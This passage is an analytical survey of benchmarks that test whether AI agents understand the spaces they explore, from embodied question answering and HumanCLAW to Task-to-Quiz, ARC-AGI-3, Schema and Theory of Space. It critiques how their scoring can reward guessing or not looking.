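where lᵢ is the length of the reference route and pᵢ is the distance the robot moved. If the reference route is 6 metres long and the robot drives 12 metres before giving a perfect, grounded answer, it gets 100% for consistency and 50% on the path-weighted score.

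Jiang and colleagues compared several explorers, including their own system, Fine-EQA, which moves toward the edges of the area it has explored until it finds a room relevant to the question, then searches that room more closely. They also scored models that could not explore, for which only the correctness mark is meaningful.

| Who answers | Correctness only | With grounding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, from the question alone | 59.2% | |
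| GPT-4o-mini, from images along the reference route | 58.4% | |
| Robot exploring at random | 62.8% | 37.0% |
| Robot exploring frontiers | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Fine-EQA | 64.0% | 40.6% |
| People, from the recorded route | 84.0% | |

On correctness alone, the best explorer is only about 5 points ahead of a model that never saw the building. The scale inflates all of these scores, because a completely wrong answer still gets one mark out of five, or 20%. OpenEQA avoids this by using (σ − 1)/4. On that scale, the blind model, DeepSeek-V3, gets 48.9%, the explorer, Fine-EQA, gets 54.9%, and people get 80.0%, so the blind model is still only 6 points behind the explorer.

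Random exploration beats frontier exploration on correctness alone but falls behind it when the last image must also support the answer. None of the robots got very near the things they were asked about. The reference routes averaged 6.6 metres. Fine-EQA stopped an average of 6.4 metres from its target, and the random explorer stopped 7.3 metres away, farther than the average starting distance.

The model had instructions to guess if the image did not contain enough information, and to avoid expressing uncertainty. One example in those instructions has the model pick at random whether a door is open or closed. The drop from 64.0% to 40.6% is therefore not a good measure of how readily the model makes things up. Some later tests let the agent decline to answer.

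A more serious limitation is that answers are marked against the last image alone. A robot that looked at the artwork, turned to leave and then described it correctly from memory would score zero. This mattered little in the original comparison, because the exploring robots also answered from their last image. Another weakness is that one model judges both marks, so if it misreads the image, both may be wrong. The model is also told to give a zero when the object is not in the image, which does not suit questions such as whether the bedroom has a dressing mirror, where the right answer may be no.

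Even so, checking answers against images can reveal failures that a text comparison misses. *Prune-Then-Plan* (2025), which tests a newer exploration method on both benchmarks, includes a case in which two rival systems gave answers that the snapshots they had selected didn't support.

### The same questions with different evidence

Another approach is to keep the questions fixed and change what the model receives. Garg and colleagues built a test of this kind with 200 runs through simulated houses and 800 multiple-choice questions. In each run the robot has to find a target, such as a particular painting. A reference route leads to it through one, two, three or at least four rooms, with 50 runs of each length. The questions are about things along the way, such as whether the robot saw a sink before a houseplant. A program wrote them from the simulator's log of visible objects and recorded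 which images were supposed to support each answer.

Of the 800 questions, 175 have two options, 245 have three and 380 have four, so random guessing would score an average of (175/2 + 245/3 + 380/4) / 800 = 33.0%. Garg and colleagues gave the same small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, different amounts of evidence.

| What the model receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing at random) | 33.0% |
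| The answer options | 39.0% |
| The question, the options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| The question, the options and images from its own exploration | 45.5% |
| The question, the options and the supporting images, from a replay of the reference route | 57.4% |
| The question, the options and the supporting images, from storage | 58.5% |

When the model explored for itself, it reached no targets in 200 runs. It moved 1.03 metres on average, and 172 runs ended because it was stuck. Every command it gave was in the correct format, and it scored 12 points above chance, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would not have known that the exploration had failed.

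Two pilot runs illustrate how this happens. The question in both was whether a toilet was visible in the kitchen. In one run the robot followed the reference route for 10.75 metres and reached its target, and in the other it made eight moves without making any progress. The model correctly answered "no" both times.

The overall scores of 45.4% and 45.5% are nearly equal because differences between question types cancel out, so they don't show that the model ignored its own images. With images from its own exploration, the model did worse than the blind version at saying whether an object was present (40.7% against 57.5%) and which room something was in (46.3% against 65.0%). It did better at saying which of two objects came first (57.5% against 43.8%) and whether something had gone out of view (61.8% against 36.3%). The blind version also had the name of the target's room, which the exploring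 version did not get when it answered.

The gap of 11.9 points between exploration and replay is better evidence of a failure to gather information, since the model, questions and options are the same in both. But it doesn't measure gathering alone either. The replay also selects the relevant images for each question, whereas the exploring model answers from up to six images spaced evenly along its run. The questions are also about the reference route, so an agent that never left the first room could correctly say that it had entered one room and still be marked wrong.

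Some of the failure to explore came from the set-up. The model chose each move from its current view, with no record of its earlier moves. A run ended after eight steps in a row without a change of position. Turning on the spot counted as one of these steps, so the rule could cut off a robot that was looking around.

### Faults in the questions

Garg and colleagues also checked their questions and found several ways to answer them correctly for the wrong reason. Questions about which of two objects the robot saw first have the options "Before" and "After". The model picked the right option 60.3% of the time when given only those two words, without the question, which suggests a pattern in how the program generated the answers. Four of the eight question types, which made up 397 of the 800 questions, were largely answerable from text alone.

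The question of how many rooms the robot entered can often be answered by counting the supporting images without looking at them. The images come from different rooms along the route, and their number matched the number of rooms in 69 of 116 questions, so counting them would score 59.5%. Always giving the most common answer would score 39.7%. The model scored 28.4% without images, 32.8% after exploring and 68.1% with the replay. Because counting alone scores so well, the higher score with the replay is not strong evidence that the model used what the replay showed.

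The model beat the counting rule by about 8 or 9 points. Garg and colleagues warn against attributing that margin to vision, because the model could be combining the number of images with hints in the answer options. To find out, a tester would have to supply the same number of images for every question, or replace the real images with blank ones and see whether the score drops.

Another fault has the opposite effect. Some questions ask whether an object was visible and later went out of view. In one bedroom the robot saw the bed in its first two images but not in the next five, so the answer is yes. But the program listed only the first two images as support. A model that reasons correctly from those will answer no, because the bed is visible in both, and be marked wrong. This explains why the replay scored only 39.6% on this type of question, while the model that explored for itself and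 received images from across its run scored 61.8%.

These faults, along with objects as small as 33 pixels, help explain why the model reached only 57.4% even when given the evidence. Its size probably matters too. It has 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026, although two models with 7 and 8 billion did no better with the stored images. Each condition was run only once.

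Much stronger models can answer from images about as well as people can. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol was given the right views for 196 spatial questions and scored 83.1, while an expert annotator with the same views scored 82.5. Guessing would score about 26 on the full test. Because the model was given the views, this comparison doesn't test whether it would have found them by exploring.

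The closest current evidence on this question comes from *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which let fourteen models explore scanned buildings with a camera and a few basic moves. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 5.5 got 81% right and a human tester got 87%. Another copy of the model reviewed the 19 rejected answers and attributed six to the wrong room or object, three to misread images and one to an unfinished search. It judged that seven others were defensible or had ambiguous questions, though no person checked any of these judgments. The 81% measures only accuracy, so it could include correct answers that didn't depend on what the model saw.

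### When the robot has to act on what it saw

A tester can avoid lucky guesses by giving the robot a task instead of a question. In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models control of a simulated human body and told them to find an object, walk right up to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. Every half second, the model picked a simple movement, such as a step or a turn, and other software carried it out while keeping the body balanced, so failures were unlikely to result from stumbling.

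Each stage counts only if it happened and the model recognised that it had. The model is credited with finding the couch, for instance, only if the couch fills at least 100 pixels of a 512 × 512 image and the model reports seeing it. The best model, Gemini-3.1, found the target in 64.9% of runs, reached it in 42.4%, and sat on it in 16.8% of the runs that called for sitting.

Comparing what was in view with what the model reported directly measures whether it noticed what it saw. Gemini-3.1 had the target in view in 69.9% of runs and rarely failed to report it in those runs. Siyao and colleagues conclude that recognition is not the bottleneck. That is fair for the strongest models but not for all nine, since Claude-4.8 had the target in view in 55.7% of runs but reported it in only 32.6%.

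A program then assigned one cause to every failed run.

| Stage | Failed runs | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 5,489 of 10,962 | Ineffective search, 38%; object in view but not reported, 23% |
| Reaching it | 3,706 of 5,473 | Unaware of having arrived or of being blocked, 34%; stopped too far away, 30% |
| Sitting on it | 513 of 726 | Body in the wrong place, 81%; never tried to sit, 19% |

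The most common mistake in the last stage was sitting down where there was no seat, which accounted for 58% of the failures. Ineffective search is a less definite finding than it looks, because the program checks a list of causes in a fixed order, assigns the first that fits, and labels whatever is left as ineffective search. The distance limit for reaching an object is also strict, at 20 centimetres. With a limit of 1 metre, Gemini-3.1's success rate at this stage rises from 42.4% to 52.5%, so some of the models that stopped too early had nearly arrived.

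Siyao and colleagues say the models lose track of where their own body is, and call the missing ability embodied self-awareness. They acknowledge that the models may have lacked the necessary input, because the simulated body has no sense of touch and sends no signal about its posture. A model that walks into a table can tell only because its view stops changing.

One of their experiments suggests that missing input is only part of the explanation. Before the robot makes certain movements, a short separate prompt checks the choice against the current image alone. For example, before accepting a decision to stop, it asks whether the robot has arrived. In 100 runs with the model Gemma-4-31B, removing this check cut the rate of reaching the target from 27% to 2%, while the rate of finding it fell only from 58% to 51%. The current image must often have been enough to show that the model was about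 to make a mistake. In those cases, the model had gathered the evidence but had not combined it correctly with its estimate of its progress.

Zhou and colleagues found the same mixture of causes when they examined 18 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 failed to follow a route through a simulated building. In 14 of them, the correct way had been in view at some point, but the model chose another. In ten, an obstacle blocked the robot while its movement tool reported every step as completed. In one of these runs, the robot was stuck in the doorway of the right room, and its view at step 191 was identical to its view at step 87.

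They also tried the approach on a physical robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2 controlled by Claude Fable 5. They designed the 31 trials by hand to probe particular abilities and judged the results themselves, so the counts don't estimate how often such a robot would succeed. The robot did well when everything it needed was in front of it. It passed all four trials that set a condition, such as going to the purple mouse pad if 1 + 1 is 3 and otherwise to the yellow tape. It also passed all four that asked it to report on something, including one where it identified itself from its reflection in a glass door.

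The robot was less reliable in the doorway trials, with three successes, two failures and one camera fault. In two of them it started from the same point with the same instruction, to go out through the door and turn left. In one, it cleared the doorway before turning, but in the other it turned while its hindquarters, which are behind the camera, were still in the doorway, and it got caught on the wall. In another trial the robot ordered a right-angle turn, but its legs turned it by only about 11 degrees. The software reported the requested movement rather than the actual one, so the robot set off in the wrong direction. More careful reasoning about the route could not have corrected this unless the robot had a way to notice the error.

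The robot failed both counting trials, although in these it had the information it needed. In one of the successful conditional trials, it could tell from a single view whether there was one rubbish bin or several. In one counting trial, it had to walk down a corridor and turn right after the second pillar, so it had to keep count across successive images. It miscounted the second pillar and turned after the third.

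## Quizzing an agent on an environment it has worked in

A robot's success or failure at finding a couch may not show how much it knows about the rest of the building. An evaluator can measure what an agent knows about a whole place by letting it work there for a while and then quizzing it. Human-factors researchers have tested pilots in a similar way since the late 1980s, and some of their disagreements apply to AI agents too.

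### Freezing the simulator

Mica Endsley, who developed the best-known test of situation awareness, divides it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A fighter pilot might perceive two aircraft on the radar, comprehend that they are turning to attack, and project that they will be in range within a minute.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) covers all three levels. The experimenter freezes a flight simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and questions the pilot about the situation. The experimenter then checks each answer against the simulator's records, allowing some tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour for speed. Pilots can't easily prepare, because they don't know when the freeze will come and the questions range over everything they need to know. The interruptions don't seem to affect performance much. In one trial, six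 former fighter pilots shot down almost the same number of aircraft with or without them, though six pilots are too few to rule out a small effect.

One way to validate such a test is to check whether it detects differences that should exist, such as those between experts and novices. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reports that SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) also gives 94% for SAGAT, compared with 64% for SPAM, a rival test in which operators answer questions with the displays still in view.

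Researchers disagree more about whether people with higher scores also perform better. Endsley's figures imply an average correlation of 0.46 between awareness and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that this average includes only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they used all 241 correlations from 38 of the same papers, the average fell to 0.29. A wider analysis led by Bakdash (2021), with 678 results from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness, found an average of 0.26. At that level, measured awareness is associated with only about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26² ≈ 0.07). If the link is this weak in people, an AI agent could plausibly do well on a quiz and poorly on the task, or the reverse.

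Another objection is that questions asked while the simulation is frozen test memory. A pilot who checks the altimeter when needed may not memorise the altitude, and so may fail a question about it despite flying just as well. De Winter, Eisma, Cabrall and colleagues (2018) argue that freeze tests capture only what operators remember and can put into words. In their data, scores on these tests were low and only weakly related to task performance, and they proposed tracking eye movements instead. Endsley's review found that SAGAT does not rely too heavily on memory. It also found that SPAM, which leaves the displays on so that operators don't have to answer from memory, interfered with their work in 40% of the studies examined.

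A language-model agent that keeps its whole history in its context window can look up its earlier observations while answering the quiz, so a correct answer may mean only that it found the right line in that history.

### A quiz that allows for what the agent saw

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* introduced Task-to-Quiz, a test of this kind for language-model agents, in January 2026. A program first generates a text-based world with rooms, doors, containers and keys. By default, it locks 40% of the doors or containers in the area the agent can reach, while ensuring the agent can still get everywhere it needs to. It also adds useless keys and other objects as distractions. The small worlds have 3 to 5 rooms and the large ones 16 to 20.

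The program then picks tasks that will take the agent through as much of the world as possible. For each room and object, it generates a task with a solution and lists what the agent would pass or handle along the way. Fetching an apple from the kitchen, for example, might cover the living room, the bedroom and a chest. The program repeatedly adds the task that covers the most remaining items, giving objects and interactions more weight than rooms, until every item is covered.

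It writes the quiz from the same underlying facts. If the world's code places the apple in the kitchen, one question is "Where is the apple?" Each question has prerequisites, which resemble the checkpoints used to measure exploration. The agent must have entered the kitchen to answer the question about the apple, and must have tried to open a box to know that it was locked. If an agent has not met the prerequisites, the right answer for that agent becomes "non-answerable". This is meant to avoid penalizing agents for things they had no chance to see.

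The first of the two scores is the task success rate, over N tasks:

TSR = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise. The second is the environment understanding score, over M questions:

EUS = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[âⱼ = aⱼ*]

Here âⱼ is the agent's answer to question j. The right answer aⱼ* is the fact if the agent met the prerequisites and "non-answerable" otherwise.

The full test has 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. Four models took it with their whole history in the context window, with these results in percent:

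| | GPT-5.1 | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68.75 | 61.16 | 63.84 | 34.38 |
| Quiz, all questions | 50.23 | 52.41 | 54.25 | 58.55 |
| Where is an object? | 62.52 | 62.85 | 68.41 | 63.38 |
| Which places connect? | 51.66 | 56.40 | 59.48 | 69.87 |
| In which direction? | 45.68 | 53.33 | 53.09 | 58.90 |
| Which key fits? | 43.53 | 38.24 | 49.41 | 44.30 |
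| Is it open, closed or locked? | 35.93 | 35.65 | 27.58 | 43.65 |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but scored 8 points lower on the quiz. The researchers conclude from results like these that completing tasks in an environment is different from knowing the environment. They also cite GLM-4.6, which completed every task in the small worlds and far fewer in the large ones, while its quiz score stayed fairly steady.

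### Credit for not having looked

Some of this contrast may come from the scoring. Suppose two agents are equally good at the quiz. Each gets 50% of the answerable questions right and correctly replies "non-answerable" to 80% of the others. One agent explored enough to make 80% of the questions answerable, and the other only 40%. Their scores are

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%

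The agent that saw less gains 12 points. In the extreme case, an agent that never left its first room could get nearly full marks by describing that room correctly and answering "non-answerable" to every other question.

Qwen3-32B probably saw less of each world than GPT-5.1, since it failed about two-thirds of its tasks, although an agent can also wander a lot in a failed run. Its biggest leads over GPT-5.1 are on questions about connections (18 points) and directions (13 points). The researchers counted credit for stating a fact separately from credit for answering "non-answerable", and found that agents often earned the second kind on these questions because they had not visited the places concerned. The two models are less than a point apart on the location of objects, where agents had usually met the prerequisites.

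So the comparison doesn't show that Qwen3-32B knew more about these worlds, though it does suggest that a model which completed half as many tasks could locate objects about as well. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models had the evidence to answer, or give both models the same recorded run. GLM-4.6's quiz score could have stayed steady for a similar reason, if it left more of the larger worlds unvisited.

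The scoring also complicates the researchers' main diagnosis, that agents explore too little. They base this partly on low scores on questions about whether things were open or locked, which an agent often has to find out by trying them. But an agent that never tried the box loses nothing if it says it doesn't know. It loses the point by claiming to know, or by trying the box and still answering wrong. The researchers found that models did poorly on these questions whether or not they had the evidence, so lack of exploration can't be the whole explanation. The wording may also have made the questions harder, because the prompt asked about the world's initial state, so the right answer was still "locked" even if the agent had since unlocked the box.

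The researchers paired GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B with each of three memory systems, which store selected or summarised information and retrieve it later. In all nine pairings the agent completed fewer tasks than with its full history, and in seven it also scored lower on the quiz. With a system called Mem0, GLM-4.6 completed 39% of tasks, down from 61%, and scored 46% on the quiz, down from 52%. The researchers suspect that the summaries dropped details such as which key fitted which lock and failed to capture the overall layout. That is plausible for worlds small enough that the full history fits in the context window, but we can infer little from it about longer jobs whose history doesn't fit.

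One of the two exceptions, Qwen3-32B with a system called A-MEM, again casts doubt on the quiz score. It had the highest quiz score of any agent, 60.29%, but tied for the fewest tasks completed, 18.30%.

### What recall leaves untested

Even with perfect scoring, most of these questions are about facts that appeared in the agent's history. Suppose an agent sees that a lamp with two switches is off when both are down, off when only the left one is up, and on when both are up. It can answer any question about these three settings by looking them up. But it hasn't seen the lamp with only the right switch up, and two rules fit what it has seen. If the lamp needs both switches, it will stay off, but if the left switch does nothing, it will come on.

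A question about the fourth setting tests prediction, because the answer is not in the history. The agent has to work it out from a rule, or notice that it can't and try the switch. A test of transfer would put the agent in a similar room with the left switch jammed down. An agent that had only learned to push both switches up would be stuck, while one that knew the rule could tell whether the lamp could still be lit.

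This is why prediction and transfer are stronger evidence of understanding than recall. An agent can still guess correctly, so a tester needs to ask many such questions. Failure is also harder to interpret, because the agent may never have tried the setting that would have revealed the rule, or it may know the rule but plan badly.

### Changing the world before the test

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called WorldTest that puts this idea into practice. In the first phase, the agent explores an environment with no goal or reward. It may reset the environment as often as it likes and decides when to stop. In the second phase, it faces a challenge that the tester creates by altering the environment or adding a goal. The tester tells the agent in advance what type of challenge to expect, but not the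 details. Only the agent's behaviour in the second phase counts, so the same test works for people and programs, however they represent what they have learned.

AutumnBench applies this to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 squares by 16, with moving objects and hidden rules. Some resemble video games, and others simulate things like plant growth. Each world has three challenges, for 129 in all:

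- Prediction: the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- Change detection: one of the rules changes partway through, and the agent must report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for a premature one.
- Planning: the agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored higher in every environment and on every type of challenge, but the human score is deliberately generous. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores to represent an engaged participant. On a pass-or-fail problem, this gives full marks even if only about five of the twenty succeeded. Each model had a single attempt. The study therefore compared the models with a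 composite of good human performances, and a typical participant would have scored closer to the models.

The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. Resets made up 12.5% of the distinct actions people tried, and waiting to see what would happen made up another 12.5%. For every model, the two together came to less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat much the same moves after a reset as before it, while models did this much less. An experimenter repeats moves this way to find out whether a result holds or what difference one change makes.

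The models also had trouble revising their beliefs. In the prediction challenges, they sometimes recognised that a new observation contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still answered according to the old rule. Warrier and colleagues point out that they have shown only an association between resets and better scores. To show that resets help, researchers would have to encourage or prevent them and measure the effect on scores.

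### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents turn-based games in which the player receives no instructions or objective. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has up to seven actions. Each public game has six to ten levels that share basic rules. Later levels add new objects or constraints, so the player has to transfer what it has learned.

The score measures how quickly the player learns. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a player gets full credit for finishing a level in the same number of actions as the human baseline, somewhat more for using fewer, partial credit for using more, and none for not finishing. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level while playing the game for the first time. Later levels carry more weight.

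Models scored close to zero when the benchmark was new. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The foundation's staff reviewed 160 replays and found that, most often, a model noticed what an action did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to paint the required pattern.

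Another game shows why success on a single level is weak evidence of understanding. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them into place, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

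Scores have risen sharply since July 2026, when GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

The software around the model accounts for some of the highest scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups at the same level of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 98.6% with OpenAI's own system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The standard set-up also supplies all the information needed to solve each game, so much of the 36-point gap probably reflects how well the model could retain what it had worked out. With OpenAI's system, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96%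 of levels.

ARC-AGI-3 can therefore no longer separate the strongest models. ARC Prize also notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations. An agent that learns such a game faster than people do has shown it can infer rules and use them, which is much more than recalling what it saw. But this does not show whether it would do as well in an office where other people keep moving things.

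### Checking predictions along the way

A game score still reflects both knowledge of the rules and skill at planning. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to examine the two separately. The model writes its theory of the game as a program that takes the current state and an action and predicts what the player will see next. The system replays the whole history through this program and reports every prediction that doesn't match. Once the program matches the history, the model can use it to search for a plan without making any moves in the game. While the plan runs, the system compares each prediction with what happens and stops at the first mismatch.

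On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this system and 58.7% in an ordinary coding set-up, where it could also run code and keep notes. Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time, with Claude Opus 4.8 playing the ten games that had taken people the most actions.

| Version of the system | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
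| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No check while acting | 52.4% |

Removing the check during action did the most damage. In one level, the model had to carry a symbol to a goal before its energy ran out, and it assumed that it could use each refuelling station more than once. It then received evidence that this was wrong, but without the check, nothing made it compare that evidence with what it expected. It followed its plan for another 42 actions, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

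The check against the history caught a different kind of mistake. In a game about mirrored shapes, the model revised its program to fit the current level better. Without the check, it didn't detect that the program's agreement with the history had fallen from 97.7% to 65.2%.

A program that predicts correctly does not guarantee good play. In a later level of the refuelling game, the version of the system without a planner started with a program that had passed all 252 checks against its history, but worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. The complete system took 65.

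## Building and revising a map of unfamiliar rooms

An agent that explores for itself and then does badly on a quiz may have seen too little, or it may have failed to use what it saw. Zhang and colleagues built *Theory of Space*, the February 2026 benchmark that the working definition of understanding comes from, to distinguish these two problems. They ask a model questions after it explores on its own, and ask the same questions again when it is given the record of a program's more thorough exploration.

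### The rooms and the questions

Each scene has three connected rooms, each a six-by-six grid with four household objects. Every object has coordinates and faces north, south, east or west. The agent starts at a random position. It knows how many rooms there are and which objects they contain, but not where anything is. It can go to something it sees, turn by a multiple of 90 degrees, or observe whatever lies within a 90-degree field of view. Another action gives an object's exact coordinates, but the models rarely used it. The agent's only task at this stage is to learn the layout, and it decides when to stop, up to a limit of 20 steps.

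The same 100 layouts exist in two versions. In the text version, an observation reads something like "chair is front-left and near", where "near" means at most two squares away. In the image version, the agent receives a rendered picture and also has reference pictures that show how large things look at known distances and which side of each object is its front.

Afterwards the agent answers nine kinds of question, three of each per scene, or 2,700 in all. Five concern routes and single viewpoints:

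- In which direction, and how far, does one object lie from another?
- Where would an object appear to someone standing at a second object and facing the way it faces?
- Given a view, at which object is the viewer standing?
- What would the agent see after a given series of moves?
- Which moves would lead to a given view?

The other four require something closer to a map:

- What are the coordinates of all the objects?
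- If the walls were gone and the agent turned in a full circle, in what order would the objects come straight ahead?
- What would the agent see from given coordinates?
- From which coordinates would it have a given view?

In the active setting, the agent answers from its own exploration. In the passive setting, it answers from the record of a program's exploration. The image version uses a program called SCOUT, which is unrelated to the object-labelling robot of the same name. SCOUT looks in all four directions, then does the same in the next room, and covers the scene in about nine steps. One sweep isn't enough in the text version, because descriptions like "near" and "front-left" leave several squares where an object could be. The text version therefore uses a second program, STRATEGIST, which starts with the same sweep. It then repeatedly picks the object with the most possible positions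 left and moves to wherever it can best narrow them down, until it has determined every object's position.

### Counting the positions that remain

For the text version, Zhang and colleagues measure what an explorer has gathered with a normalised information gain:

E = 1 − Σᵢ log₂ max(1, Cᵢ) / (N log₂ M)

N is the number of objects, and M is the number of positions each could occupy at the start. Cᵢ is the number of positions for object i still consistent with the agent's observations. Suppose there are two objects with 16 possible positions each, so the initial uncertainty is 2 × log₂ 16 = 8 bits. If exploration leaves 1 position for the first object and 4 for the second, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 1 + log₂ 4 = 0 + 2 = 2 bits, and E = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. In the benchmark, each object starts with 400 possible squares, or about 8.6 bits, so twelve objects start with roughly 104 bits.

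A program computes Cᵢ by elimination. If the agent has learned that the chair is near the lamp, the program removes every possible chair square that has no possible lamp square nearby. It then does the same for the lamp and any other object this affects, until nothing changes. It never removes the true position, but it can leave squares that a full search would rule out, so E may slightly understate what the observations imply.

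Because the program does the deducing, E measures only information gathering. In the text version, GPT-5.2 gained information fastest at first but levelled off and finished below Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three reached the full certainty that STRATEGIST achieves.

### Dividing up the shortfall

When Zhang and colleagues supplied a correct map along with the questions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered about 95% of them correctly, which gives a ceiling. The difference between a model's active and passive scores roughly measures what it loses in gathering information, and the difference between its passive score and 95% roughly measures what it loses in comprehension.

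| | Active score | Passive score | Lost in gathering | Lost in comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 46.0% | 57.1% | 11.1 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 57.3% | 60.5% | 3.2 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0% | 90.4% | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 | 8.5 |

Zhang and colleagues describe active exploration as a main bottleneck, and a summary from the Stanford AI Lab emphasizes it even more. This fits GPT-5.2's results in the text version, where it lost four times as much in gathering information as in comprehending it. But in the image version, GPT-5.2 lost more than three times as much in comprehension as in gathering, and Gemini 3 Pro more than ten times as much. Perfect exploration would have helped these two models only modestly when they worked from images.

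Comprehension here includes recognizing what is in the images. Zhang and colleagues also ran SCOUT in the text version, and with its short records GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%. With images instead of text, but the same explorer and layouts, they scored 57.1% and 60.5%. That drop of 26 or 27 points is more than two-thirds of each model's comprehension loss. The comparison is approximate, since a picture and a line of text don't carry exactly the same information, but it suggests that reasoning about the layout was the smaller problem.

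The SCOUT records also show that GPT-5.2 lost points in the text version by not looking all the way round each room. A plain sweep would have raised its score from 72.0% to 83.9%, and STRATEGIST's careful narrowing down added only another 6.5 points. GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw one, leaving the current room half explored, whereas Gemini 3 Pro usually looked all the way round first. Both models were less thorough with images but still took more steps than SCOUT, averaging 17.2 for GPT-5.2 and 13.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about nine for SCOUT.

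Better exploration helped most on questions about the whole scene. With images, using SCOUT's record raised GPT-5.2's score from 59.7% to 83.3% for listing objects in order around a circle, and from 43.4% to 64.8% for giving all the coordinates. But on questions about how things look from another object's position, it scored 36.7% with its own exploration and 35.0% with SCOUT's. Those questions depend on which way an object faces, which GPT-5.2 was very bad at seeing.

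Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between active and passive scores widens as they add rooms. For GPT-5.2 with text, it grew from 14.5 points with two rooms to 18.4 with three and 20.5 with four. It also widened for both models with images, but for Gemini 3 Pro with text it shrank from 6.1 to 5.0 to 3.5.

People exploring for themselves scored 96.4% with images, taking 9.8 steps on average, and 86.7% with text. Only three people took part, in five scenes of each version, but with images they scored 39 points higher than the best model. Unlike the people, every model scored lower with images than with text.

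### A map at every step

To see where comprehension fails, Zhang and colleagues ask the model to write out its map after each step of exploration. It gives the coordinates and facing of every object it has seen so far, with its starting point as the origin, and then a second, local map of only what is in view. The researchers score these maps in several ways:

- Perception compares the local map with the truth, for objects that have just come into view for the first time.
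- Consistency compares the local map with the global map from the same step.
- Stability checks whether the entry for each object seen earlier is at least as accurate as it was one step before.
- Correctness compares the final global map with the truth.

The score for positions is

(K/N) · e^(−RMSE/L)

where K of the N objects are on the map, RMSE is the typical error in their positions, and L is the typical distance of objects from the origin. A map that includes every object with a typical error of half L scores e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

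| | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of position | 72.4% | 68.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Consistency of position | 58.7% | 68.3% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Stability of position | 56.4% | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| Position in the final map | 42.0% | 62.5% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Perception of facing | 33.5% | 43.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Facing in the final map | 20.2% | 32.2% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

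Given images, GPT-5.2 placed new objects fairly well but ended with a poor map. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model often records a fact correctly and later overwrites it with a wrong one. The model was bad at identifying facing directions from the start. With only four directions to choose from, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

The overwriting is real, but these scores probably exaggerate it. The stability check fails an entry for getting any worse at all, so moving a chair by one square counts the same as losing it. That would explain why a third of the checks fail even in the text version, where the final positions are reasonably good. The drop from 72.4% to 42.0% has other causes too. The final map loses marks for objects the agent never saw. The agent also has to know where it is standing to enter an object on the global map, and GPT-5.2 scored only 64.7%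 at tracking this. For Gemini 3 Pro with images, the drop was only 6 points.

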